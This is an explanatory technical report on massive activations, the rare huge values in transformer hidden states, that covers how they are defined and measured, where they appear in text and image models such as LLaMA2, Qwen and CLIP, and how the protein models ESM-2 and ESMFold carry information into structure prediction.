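# Massive activations in transformers and in protein language and folding models

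## What are hidden states, and how do protein language and folding models use them?

A massive activation is a single number inside a transformer that is hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical numbers around it. Transformers are the neural networks behind today's text models, and biologists use the same design to model proteins. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found the effect in a wide range of text models and named it. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized and continuous embedding compressions of protein sequence and structure*, later reported it in ESM-2, a transformer that learns from protein sequences, and in ESMFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from ESM-2's internal numbers. Judging whether text and protein models share one phenomenon requires knowing where massive activations occur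 and what later layers do with them.

### The hidden state

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text model and single amino acids in a protein model. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. At every depth, the lists form a table called the hidden state, which many researchers call the "residual stream", with one row per token and one column per channel. An activation is one entry in this table, identified by its layer, token and channel.

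A protein of 300 amino acids takes up 302 rows in each table in ESM-2, because the software adds a start token and an end token. The version of ESM-2 inside ESMFold has 2,560 channels, so each layer outputs about 773,000 activations for such a protein. Training determines what each channel encodes, which may not be anything a person could name.

Sun and colleagues write the work of layer $\ell$ as

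$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after that layer, a table of $T$ tokens by $d$ channels, and $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ stands for everything the layer computes. The layer does not replace its input. It computes a correction and adds it. Applying the equation from the bottom of the stack to the top gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathcal{F}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

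so every entry in the last hidden state is a running total of what all the layers added at that position.

Suppose layer 2 adds 2,000 to one channel of the first token, and later layers add small values such as −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The entry stays near 2,000 without any layer maintaining it, and goes away only if a later layer adds a value close to −2,000 to the same token and channel. A large value that stays flat across thirty layers is therefore a sign of one large addition rather than thirty.

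### Inside a layer

$\mathcal{F}_\ell$ consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block adds its own result to the hidden state.

Attention is the only place where information moves between tokens. Three learned matrices turn each token's row into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by the square root of their length $d_h$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

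$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A layer runs many such computations side by side, called heads, each with its own matrices, and a further matrix merges their outputs. The weights are always positive and always sum to one, so a head has no direct way to switch itself off. If no token holds anything useful, the weight still has to land somewhere. (This is one of the ideas behind attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever their content.)

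The feed-forward block processes each row separately. It multiplies the row by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to $d$ channels: $\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. The usual choices of $\phi$ leave large positive inputs almost unchanged, so nothing in the block caps the size of its output, and with the right weights a single block can add a number in the thousands.

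Layer normalization keeps the inputs to these blocks at a steady scale. For one token's row $x$, it subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the $d$ channels, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ to each channel. A cheaper variant, RMSNorm, skips the mean and the offset and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_c x_c^2 + \epsilon}}$$

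Here $\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The placement of this step strongly affects large activations. The original transformer normalized the hidden state itself after each addition, which rescaled the running total. Most current models are "pre-norm", meaning they normalize only the copy that goes into a block and leave the running total unchanged.

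$$a = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = a + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{Norm}(a))$$

Pre-norm allows a value in the thousands to persist despite a network's many normalization steps. The lecture notes *Protein Language Models* (2026) list pre-norm among ESM-2's design choices, so values in its hidden states can grow in the same way.

In a pre-norm model, normalization reduces a giant value before each block receives it, but also shrinks everything else in the row. Suppose a row of 2,560 channels has one entry at 1,000 and the rest around 0.3. Normalization divides each entry by the row's root mean square, about 20, so before the learned gain the big entry becomes roughly 51 and the others roughly 0.015. Making the big entry ten times larger would barely change the 51, because a normalized entry can't exceed $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of channels, but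 it would shrink the others tenfold again.

### Proteins as text, and ESM-2

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard types. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue and represent each type with a letter, so a protein can be written as a string such as MKTVRQ. The chain folds into a particular shape, and the protein's function depends heavily on that shape. Natural selection tends to remove mutations that ruin the fold, which leaves statistical traces in the surviving sequences.

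Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, bet that a model good enough at filling in missing amino acids would have to pick up those traces. They trained the ESM-2 family on about 65 million distinct protein sequences, with no structures at all. For each sequence $x$ the training procedure hides a random set $M$ of positions, 15% of the total, and minimizes

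$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})$$

which rewards the model for giving high probability to the true amino acid at each hidden position, given all the positions still showing. Lin and colleagues measure success by perplexity, roughly the number of amino acids the model is still choosing among. Random guessing scores 20 and a perfect model 1. Their smallest model, with 8 million parameters, reached 10.45 and the largest, with 15 billion, reached 6.37. Structure did turn up inside: a simple linear read-out of ESM-2's attention weights predicts which residues touch in the folded protein, and it gets better as the models grow.

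Two models in the family matter most here. *Evolutionary Scale Modeling*, Facebook AI Research's page for the released code, lists 33 layers and 1,280 channels for the 650-million-parameter version, and 36 layers and 2,560 channels for the 3-billion-parameter version. ESMFold uses the larger model.

ESM-2's fill-in-the-blank objective lets it predict a hidden amino acid from the chain on both sides, so every token can attend to every other. Keras' *ESMBackbone model*, a software documentation page, describes the network as a "bi-directional" encoder. Text generators such as LLaMA, by contrast, learn to predict the next token, so they must not have access to it. Their attention is causal, which means that token $i$ can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and the weights on all later tokens are zero.

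Under causal attention, the first token can attend only to itself, so its row is the same whatever text follows. It is also the only token that every other token can attend to, which Sun and colleagues suggest is a reason why text models keep massive activations there. Under bidirectional attention, every token can attend to every other token, so all tokens are equally visible and the first token's row changes with the rest of the protein.

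ESM-2 gets the same start token at the front of every protein. Facebook AI Research advises against using that token's hidden state as a summary of the protein, because training never supervised it. But the token is always present and has no amino acid to represent, so it might be a convenient place to keep a constant. Large values could therefore appear there, though causal masking can't be the reason.

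### From ESM-2 to a folded structure

ESMFold joins three modules: ESM-2, a folding trunk and a structure module. Lin and colleagues trained the trunk and structure module on about 325,000 experimentally determined structures and about 12 million structures they had predicted with AlphaFold2. They kept ESM-2 frozen. ESMFold works from a single sequence, without the collection of related sequences that AlphaFold2 needs for each protein.

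A large activation in ESM-2 has to pass through the handover between ESM-2 and the trunk. In Meta's released code, ESM-2 returns 37 tables for a protein: the input embedding and the outputs of the 36 layers. The code removes the rows for the start and end tokens, then averages the tables with weights from a softmax over 37 learned numbers. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Structure, Not Sequence* that the final layer gets 0.90 of the weight.

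So a huge value on the start token never enters the trunk directly, and can only affect it by changing the residues' rows through attention inside ESM-2. A huge value on a residue does enter the trunk, but the average shrinks it greatly if it disappears before the final layer. If the other 36 tables shared the remaining 0.10 of the weight evenly, a value of 1,000 that lasted through thirty middle layers and then vanished would add about 80 to the average, which could still be much larger than the neighboring values.

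After averaging, the code applies layer normalization and a small two-step network that reduces each residue's 2,560 channels to 1,024. It then adds a learned vector for the residue's amino acid type. The result is the trunk's initial sequence representation, with 1,024 numbers per residue.

The trunk also keeps a pair representation, which holds a vector of 128 numbers for every pair of residues. For a protein of 300 residues, that is 11.5 million numbers, compared with about 307,000 in the sequence representation. The pair representation starts at zero, and the trunk then adds a learned vector to each pair based on how far apart the two residues are along the chain. All separations beyond 32 in the same direction share one vector.

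The trunk has 48 blocks, and Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, give a clear account of what each one does. The block first updates the sequence representation by attention, with one extra term in the score:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + \beta(z_{ij})$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the pair vector for residues $i$ and $j$, and $\beta$ is a learned linear function that maps it to one number per head, so the pair table influences which residues exchange information. The block then updates the pair table using products and differences of the two residues' rows, and refines the entry for $i$ and $j$ using the entries that link each of them to a third residue. Residual connections throughout add each update to the existing values in both tables, so a large number can persist in the trunk for the same reason it can in ESM-2.

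Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues also tested what the two tables do by copying parts of them from one protein's run into another's. Copying sequence states changed the predicted fold mainly in early blocks, and copying pair states mainly in later ones. By the late blocks, a linear read-out of the pair table recovers the distances between residues well ($R^2$ of about 0.9). When the researchers multiplied the whole pair table by a factor between 0 and 2 just before the structure module, the predicted protein expanded or contracted accordingly. The size of the values in the pair table therefore affects the predicted geometry, at least when all of them change together.

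Meta's trunk code runs the 48 blocks four times by default. After each pass the structure module, a further stack of 8 blocks, turns the two tables into 3D coordinates. The next pass starts from the original inputs plus layer-normalized copies of the previous results and a coarse map of the predicted distances. Lin and colleagues call this recycling. The coordinates from the last pass are the prediction. (A successor exists, Biohub's *ESMFold2* (2026), which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, but Lu, Yan and colleagues studied the original.)

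### TM-score and pLDDT

Researchers who tamper with ESMFold's activations need a way to say how much damage they did, and two measures do most of that work.

TM-score compares two structures of the same protein after laying one over the other as well as possible. With $L$ residues and a distance $d_i$ between the two positions of residue $i$,

$$\mathrm{TM} = \max \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{1}{1 + (d_i/d_0)^2}, \qquad d_0 = 1.24\sqrt[3]{L-15} - 1.8$$

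where distances are in ångströms and the maximum runs over ways of superimposing the structures. The score runs from 0 to 1. A residue in exactly the right place contributes fully and a badly misplaced one contributes almost nothing, so one loose end does not sink the whole score. The scale $d_0$ grows with the protein to keep scores comparable across lengths. Lin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the threshold for getting the overall fold right. By their count ESMFold averages 0.83 on CAMEO, a set of 194 recently solved structures, and 0.68 on CASP14, a set of 51 proteins chosen for difficulty; AlphaFold2 averages 0.88 and 0.85. The reference in those tests is an experimental structure, but the formula works equally well between two predictions, and then a high score means only that they agree.

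pLDDT is the model's own estimate of its accuracy. The quantity it estimates, LDDT (local distance difference test), takes the distances under 15 Å in the true structure and asks what share of them the prediction reproduces, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. LDDT is also how Lin and colleagues measured what each module contributes. A version of ESMFold with only 8 trunk blocks scored 0.74 on CAMEO, which fell to 0.66 without the trunk and to 0.58 without the language model.

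Computing LDDT requires a known structure. pLDDT is an estimate of LDDT that a small network predicts for each residue from the structure module's internal states. Some authors report it from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100, and values above 0.7 (or 70) conventionally count as confident. pLDDT tracks real accuracy well in normal use, but it is harder to interpret under an intervention, because a change to ESMFold's internal numbers can disturb the confidence estimate as well as the structure.

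## What counts as a massive activation, and how is one found?

Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if it passes two tests: its magnitude must exceed 100, and it must be "at least or around" 1,000 times the median for that hidden state. They call this definition "loose but broad". For the entry at token $t$ and channel $c$ after layer $\ell$, it amounts to

$$|h_\ell[t,c]| > 100 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|h_\ell[t,c]|}{\operatorname{median}|h_\ell|} \gtrsim 1000$$

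where the median runs over the magnitudes of all $T \times d$ entries in the table.

Whether an activation counts as massive depends mostly on the ratio. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that the row for the token with the largest value in Gemma-2-27B, a text model from Google, had a median magnitude of 122. A floor of 100 with no ratio would therefore count more than half of that row as massive.

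### The procedure

Sun and colleagues used 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each from RedPajama, an open collection of text for training language models. One of their main test cases was LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 channels, so each layer's output held about 16.8 million activations per sequence. The procedure is simple enough to write as a short algorithm:

1. Run one sequence through the model and save the hidden state after each layer, once both the attention block and the feed-forward block have added their results.
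2. Take the absolute value of every entry.
3. For each layer, list the few largest magnitudes (three, in their plots) with the token and channel of each, and compute the median magnitude.
4. Repeat for every sequence. Average the largest magnitudes across sequences, then the second largest, and so on, and average the medians.
5. Plot these averages against the layer number.

The result is a top-against-median profile, with a few lines for the largest magnitudes and one for the median. Step 2 matters because massive activations can be positive or negative. In LLaMA2-7B the two largest average about 2,557 and −1,507, and a search for the largest signed value would miss the negative one.

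The positions recorded in step 3 are needed because a flat line at 2,000 could come from one entry that persists through the network or from a different entry at every layer. Sun and colleagues found that each of the top three stayed at the same position through most of the middle layers. The plot also can't be used to count massive activations, because it shows only the top three values and would miss a fourth.

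The result can depend on where values are measured and in what number format. Chen and colleagues recorded values inside the blocks as well as in the hidden states. The overall maximum was in a hidden state in 22 of 24 models, but in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it was in the output of a feed-forward block. The common 16-bit format float16 can't represent values above about 65,500, so measuring some models requires a wider format.

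Adding a beginning-of-sequence token, which many text models accept before the text, can also change where massive activations appear. Sun and colleagues left this token out by default. When they added it, the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B stayed where they were, but some of those in Mixtral-8x7B moved to the new token. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, ran every model with and without the token, because text models normally run with it. Their runs with the token are the closer match for ESM-2, whose software always adds a start token.

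Averaging across inputs seems to do little harm in text models. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) used only 10 sequences and found that the ratio of the largest magnitude to the median varied by about 4% to 7% between sequences. But if a spike appeared in only half of the inputs, the average would look the same as if every input had a spike half as large, so the individual values are worth keeping.

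### A worked example: LLaMA2-7B

Sun and colleagues list the largest magnitudes in one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, along with a median of 0.2. Because they give the median to only one significant digit, its true value could be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25. The true ratios of these magnitudes to the median could therefore be up to a third higher or a fifth lower than those calculated from 0.2.

| Rank | Magnitude | Ratio if median is 0.15 | Ratio if median is 0.20 | Ratio if median is 0.25 |
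|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,622.0 | 17,480 | 13,110 | 10,488 |
| 2 | 1,547.0 | 10,313 | 7,735 | 6,188 |
| 3 | 802.0 | 5,347 | 4,010 | 3,208 |
| 4 | 477.3 | 3,182 | 2,387 | 1,909 |
| 5 | 156.9 | 1,046 | 785 | 628 |
| 10 | 45.7 | 305 | 229 | 183 |

The top four values qualify however the median was rounded, and the tenth meets neither criterion. The value 156.9 is borderline. It exceeds the floor of 100 but is about 785 times the printed median, and whether that counts as "around" 1,000 times is a judgment call. It would reach 1,000 times only if the true median were below 0.157, which the rounding barely allows.

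Sun and colleagues say that at most four massive activations occur in their LLaMA2-7B examples. The positions support that count, because the massive activations occur in two channels at up to two tokens, and a value of 156.9 does not fit this pattern.

In LLaMA2-13B, the exact threshold doesn't matter because the magnitudes drop sharply after the second value (1,264, 781, 51, 50.5). Mixtral-8x7B has no such gap. Its top five magnitudes are 7,100, 5,296, 1,014.5, 467.8 and 302.8, and its tenth is 182.8. The fifth is 1,009 times the printed median of 0.3, but a true median of 0.31 would put it below 1,000 times the median.

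### Stricter and looser versions

Owen and colleagues restate the definition as a test of the largest activation:

$$\max|h| > 100 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max|h| \geq 1000 \cdot \operatorname{median}|h|$$

This version drops the word "around" and gives a yes or no for a whole model, so it doesn't classify the individual activation of 156.9. LLaMA2-7B passes easily, while OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, fails. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, also drop "around" but apply the test to each activation separately, so 156.9 fails if the median is exactly 0.2. The difference matters when researchers set every massive activation to zero to observe the effect, because the definition determines which entries they change.

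Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues went the other way and dropped both thresholds. They wanted to follow large activations through training in Pythia, a family of text models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and found that the floor of 100 excluded the small ones. The largest activations in Pythia-14M stand out sharply from the rest of the model but stay well below 100. The study therefore uses the ratio itself,

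$$r_\ell(x) = \frac{\max|h_\ell(x)|}{\operatorname{median}|h_\ell(x)|}$$

with both the maximum and the median taken over the whole table for input $x$. Fully trained, Pythia-14M reaches a ratio of 83, Pythia-1.4B reaches 2,350 and Pythia-12B reaches 3,200.

A ratio of 83 is still unusually high. If activations followed a bell curve, the largest of 40,000 would be about 6 times the median magnitude, and the largest of 16.8 million about 8 times. But every network has some value of $r$, so the ratio shows how extreme the largest value is but not whether it is a massive activation. It seems reasonable to treat Pythia-14M as a weak case of the same effect if its large values also behave like those in bigger models.

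Some recent work identifies massive activations by their behavior instead of a threshold. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a different group from the one that named the effect, still plots the top three magnitudes by depth but relies on five recurring properties. The values appear only in intermediate layers, in few channels and at few tokens; the affected channels spike together; and the ratios between those channels stay almost fixed. These properties take longer to check than a ratio, but they help with borderline values such as 156.9. The paper calls the affected tokens and channels "spike tokens" and "spike channels". It numbers attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so its block 4 in LLaMA2-7B is part of layer 2. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives no cutoff and describes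 massive activations as typically fewer than ten activations that are a few orders of magnitude larger than the others.

### Why the median?

A mean or standard deviation would be a poor baseline here because massive activations inflate both. For example, a short input might have about 40,000 activations, roughly the size of the short examples in Sun and colleagues' paper. If the ordinary entries have a mean magnitude of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.35, adding the four largest values from the table above raises the mean magnitude to about 0.41 and the standard deviation to about 16, some 45 times its former value. The median barely changes, because four extra entries shift the midpoint of a sorted list of 40,000 by two places.

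With the inflated standard deviation, the top value of 2,622 is still 165 standard deviations out and easy to spot. But the value of 45.7 would be less than 3 standard deviations out and would look almost ordinary, even though it is 229 times the median.

The standard deviation also shrinks as the number of ordinary entries grows. If the same four large values were in a hidden state for 4,096 tokens, the standard deviation would be about 0.85, and 2,622 would be roughly 3,100 standard deviations from the mean. The activation would look nearly twenty times more extreme only because the text was longer.

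The size of a token's row also limits such a rule, because no entry can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ times the row's root mean square, where $d$ is the number of channels. With 4,096 channels the limit is 64, so no entry could meet a threshold of 1,000 times the root mean square. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does, however, define outliers by their deviation from the average, with an adjustable threshold. The definition has to cover weights and attention scores as well as activations, and it needs a suitable threshold for each.

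### Where the rule gives misleading answers

Whether an activation meets the minimum magnitude of 100 depends on the model's overall scale, which can be arbitrary. Multiplying a pre-norm model's input embeddings, and the final matrix and offset of every block, by 0.01 shrinks every hidden state a hundredfold. Normalization cancels the change before any block receives its input, apart from the effect of the tiny constant $\epsilon$, so the model's predictions stay the same. In LLaMA2-7B, the activation of 2,622 would become 26 and no longer count as massive, even though its ratio to the median would still be about 13,000.

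The largest activations differ widely in scale between models. Raman and colleagues report a largest early value of about −300 in LLaMA3.1-8B and −9,057 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues measured 696,320 in Google's Gemma-3-27B. A floor of 100 is about a third of the top value's magnitude in LLaMA3.1-8B and about a seven-thousandth of it in Gemma-3-27B.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a measure that does not depend on scale in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. For a vector $v$ with $d$ entries, such as one token's row, they first compute each entry's share of the total squared magnitude, $p_i = v_i^2 / \sum_j v_j^2$, and then the "concentration degree".

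$$R(v) = \log d + \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i$$

which is 0 when all entries are equally large and $\log d$ when only one is nonzero. For a row of 2,560 channels with one entry at 1,000 and the rest at 0.3, $R$ is about 7.84 out of a possible 7.85. If the large entry were 10, it would be about 1.8. Multiplying the whole row by a constant changes nothing.

Sequence length can also affect the largest magnitude. In a model with causal attention, adding text to the end leaves the existing rows unchanged, so the maximum can only stay the same or rise. The added tokens may also carry massive activations. LLaMA2-7B has two when the input contains no period or newline and four when it contains one. Chen and colleagues stopped at 4,096 tokens and say they can't tell what happens at the much longer lengths some of their models support. ESM-2 uses bidirectional attention, so a longer protein changes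 every row and the maximum could rise or fall.

Whether a model passes can depend on which median is used. Sun and colleagues define a hidden state as the full table, so their median covers all tokens. Chen and colleagues interpret the same rule as a comparison within one token's row. Under their interpretation, 20 of their 24 models pass. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails because its largest activation is 7,968 and the median in that token's row is 13.9, a ratio of about 570. But Chen and colleagues also report that only a tenth of the activations in the layer exceed 1.37. The median for the whole layer must therefore be lower than 1.37, which puts the ratio above 5,800, so the model passes under Sun and colleagues' definition.

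Comparing a value with the layer-wide median shows how far it stands out from the whole hidden state. The token's own median is also a valid baseline, and shows whether the value stands out from the other entries in the same row. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, values across the whole row are unusually large, and a few are larger still.

Three newer Qwen3.5 models also fail. Their listed peaks of 122, 956 and 132 exceed the minimum magnitude but fall below the required ratio, at about 55, 280 and 184 times the token's median. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to a low overall scale, but shrinking all of a model's activations evenly would not lower this ratio. Two models that pass, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, also have listed peaks below the required ratio, at 59 and 742 times the median. They presumably pass because of values at other tokens or layers, since a model's largest value and largest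 ratio need not occur in the same place.

### Massive activations and outlier channels

Two years before Sun and colleagues' paper, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) described a different kind of large value in *LLM.int8()*. They were trying to run text models with 8-bit numbers and found that a few channels ruined the accuracy. They called these channels "outlier features"; this report calls them "outlier channels". A channel qualifies if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions.

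Dettmers and colleagues chose these thresholds by experiment. They found that using 16-bit precision for every channel that reached 6.0 was enough to stop the loss of accuracy. They set the other two thresholds so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier channel.

In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues counted about 150,000 outlier values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in 6 channels. Massive activations typically number fewer than ten. The outlier values were at most about 20 times larger than those in other channels, while massive activations are 1,000 or more times larger.

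The thresholds of 6.0 and 100 are also on different scales. Dettmers and colleagues applied 6.0 to the inputs of the attention and feed-forward matrices, which in a pre-norm model mostly come after normalization, while Sun and colleagues' minimum of 100 applies to the hidden state before normalization. Raman and colleagues show both effects in LLaMA-7B. Massive activations in the thousands appear before normalization and remain, at smaller values, after it. The outlier channels appear after normalization, and Raman and colleagues had to remove the massive activations from the plot to make these channels easy to see.

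Sun and colleagues tested whether outlier channels overlap with the channels that have massive activations. They applied the 2022 criterion to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, also requiring a channel to meet it on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier channels in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none had massive activations.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. Two huge values among 4,096 tokens make a channel large at only about 0.05% of positions, and it would need to exceed 6.0 at about 246 positions to reach 6%. The test also shows that, in these two models, the channels with massive activations are not large at many other tokens.

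That finding comes from only two LLaMA2 models and may not hold in others. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports channels in GPT2-Medium, an older OpenAI model, that are large at every token and most extreme at the first, so the two patterns can apparently occur in the same channel.

Comparing the largest activations with the median can't distinguish a massive activation from a channel that is large at every token, because both put the largest values far above the median. Distinguishing them requires the positions of those values. If they share a channel but are spread over many tokens, the channel itself is the outlier. In the image model MAE ViT-L, Sun and colleagues found that channel 927 is uniformly large at every token, and they did not count it as a massive activation.

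## Where do massive activations appear in text and image models, and where are they absent?

In most text models, massive activations appear within one or two early layers, stay almost constant through the middle of the network, and disappear near the end. Sun and colleagues first described this pattern in 2024. Later papers found it in newer models such as Alibaba's Qwen3, but also found several exceptions. Some image models have massive activations too, but they appear later in the network and at different tokens in different images.

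### Layers in text models

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2 and barely change until layer 30 of 32. In LLaMA2-13B, they first appear at layer 4 of 40. Sun and colleagues conclude that the values in these two models don't build up over many layers.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured what each attention and feed-forward block adds to the hidden state. One or two early blocks add the massive activations, and one to four late blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to the same channels. The table converts the paper's block numbers to layers.

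| Model | Layers | Large values enter | Large values are cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations first appear between layers 2 and 7 in all ten models they examined. Their results for Qwen3-8B (layer 7) and Qwen2.5-7B (layer 4) match the table. Massive activations don't necessarily appear later in deeper networks. Mao and colleagues place the onset at layer 5 of 64 in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5-32B, and Shi and colleagues report layer 5 for another model built on the same base.

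The two groups report different starting layers for massive activations in Meta's LLaMA3.1-8B and a model built on it. Shi and colleagues find that they first appear in LLaMA3.1-8B at layer 6, or layer 7 in the instruction-tuned version. Mao and colleagues find them at layer 2 in a DeepSeek model built on LLaMA3.1-8B. Further training might have changed the starting layer, but a difference in method seems more likely. Mao and colleagues look for a feed-forward block whose output for the first token has an entry above 100 and more than ten times the median. Shi and colleagues look for a sharp jump in the overall size of the token's row. If a model's values grow in more than one step, the two tests could identify different layers.

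Shi and colleagues also report that massive activations reappear in the last two layers of the models they studied, but don't explain why. They may be seeing the cancellation shown in the table. A block that removes a value of 5,000 has to output about −5,000, so a plot of block outputs would show a second peak just as the hidden state returns to normal.

Owen and colleagues found several other profiles among the 18 text models they tested. In Falcon-2-11B, the largest value rises in several steps through the middle layers. In Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma-3 models, it keeps rising instead of leveling off. Owen and colleagues suggest this may be because these Gemma models normalize each block's output as well as its input.

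*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2025) reports that in the older Gemma-7B, all tokens start with very large rows. The start token stands out because the early layers shrink every other row. The late layers then enlarge those rows again. In a top-against-median profile, this should appear mainly as a dip in the median.

### Channels and tokens in text models

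Massive activations occur in fixed channels in each model. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur only in channels 1415 and 2533, whatever the text, and in LLaMA2-13B only in channels 2100 and 4743. Their values also vary little between inputs. Across 100 sequences, the standard deviation of the largest activation was about 5.5% of its average in LLaMA2-7B and about 1.1% in LLaMA2-13B.

The channel numbers have no meaning, because a model's channels could be in any order. A match between two models is informative only if one was derived from the other. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, both from Mistral AI, have massive activations in channel 2070. Sun and colleagues take this as a hint that Mixtral may have started from Mistral-7B's weights.

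The token positions vary more. Sun and colleagues sorted their models into three groups:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token, and the first period or newline | LLaMA2-7B and its chat version |
| First token, punctuation or newlines, and some words with little meaning | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

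The three LLaMA2 models fall into three different groups, so models with nearly the same design and training can have massive activations on different tokens. The words with little meaning that have massive activations include "and", "of" and "from". In LLaMA2-70B, number tokens such as "2" also have them, but only in some contexts, such as dates. In Mixtral, most of the tokens with massive activations are near the start of a long text.

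Training a model to follow instructions mostly leaves the positions and values of its massive activations unchanged. In Mixtral, however, the massive activations on newline tokens disappeared.

Whether the first token develops massive activations depends far more on its position than on its meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in each model's vocabulary at the start of the input, one at a time. Depending on the model, between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens developed massive activations in that position, but they rarely did so in later positions. Most of the tokens that didn't develop them at the start were rare characters from scripts with little training data.

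Mao and colleagues got a similar result when they fed sequences of five randomly chosen tokens to LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the example they plot, only the first token, the Czech word "stejně", had massive activations.

Qwen3 also follows the first-token pattern. Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B questions, mathematics problems, logic puzzles and unfinished texts, ranging from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens. The large values always appeared on the first token at the same layer. Qwen3 doesn't add a start token, so the effect can't come from the fixed embedding of a special token.

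Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models don't fit the three groups. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in these models on ordinary words, including "polished", "mass" and "cold". Each model still had few massive activations, in very few fixed channels, so the channel pattern seems to hold across more models than the token pattern.

### Text models without massive activations

The clearest negative case is OLMo-2-7B, in which Owen and colleagues found no massive activations with or without a start token.

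Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations when Owen and colleagues included the start token, but none when they left it out. That absence is only weak evidence that the models can work without massive activations, because they apparently depend on the start token and worked badly without it. On a set of Wikipedia articles, removing the token raised Gemma-2-9B's perplexity from 6.4 to 123 and Gemma-7B's from 6.4 to about 311 million.

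Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations at the start token in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They appear even though each attention head in the GPT-OSS models has an extra learned score that can absorb attention, which lets the head place less than its full weight on real tokens.

### Image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares called patches and treats each patch as a token. Many also add a class token and use its final row to classify the image. Every token can attend to every other, as in ESM-2.

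Sun and colleagues examined the ViT-L versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, which have 24 layers and 1,024 channels. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions. Meta trained DINOv2 on unlabeled images and MAE to fill in hidden image patches.

CLIP and DINOv2 had fewer than four massive activations per image. As in text models, they occurred in fixed channels, and their values changed little across 1,000 images. But they occurred in different patches from image to image. They also appeared much later than in text models, at layer 13 of 24 in CLIP. In DINOv2 they had disappeared by the final layer's output.

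These results show that massive activations don't require causal attention. Without it, no position has the built-in advantage of the first token in a text model, which may be why the location varies.

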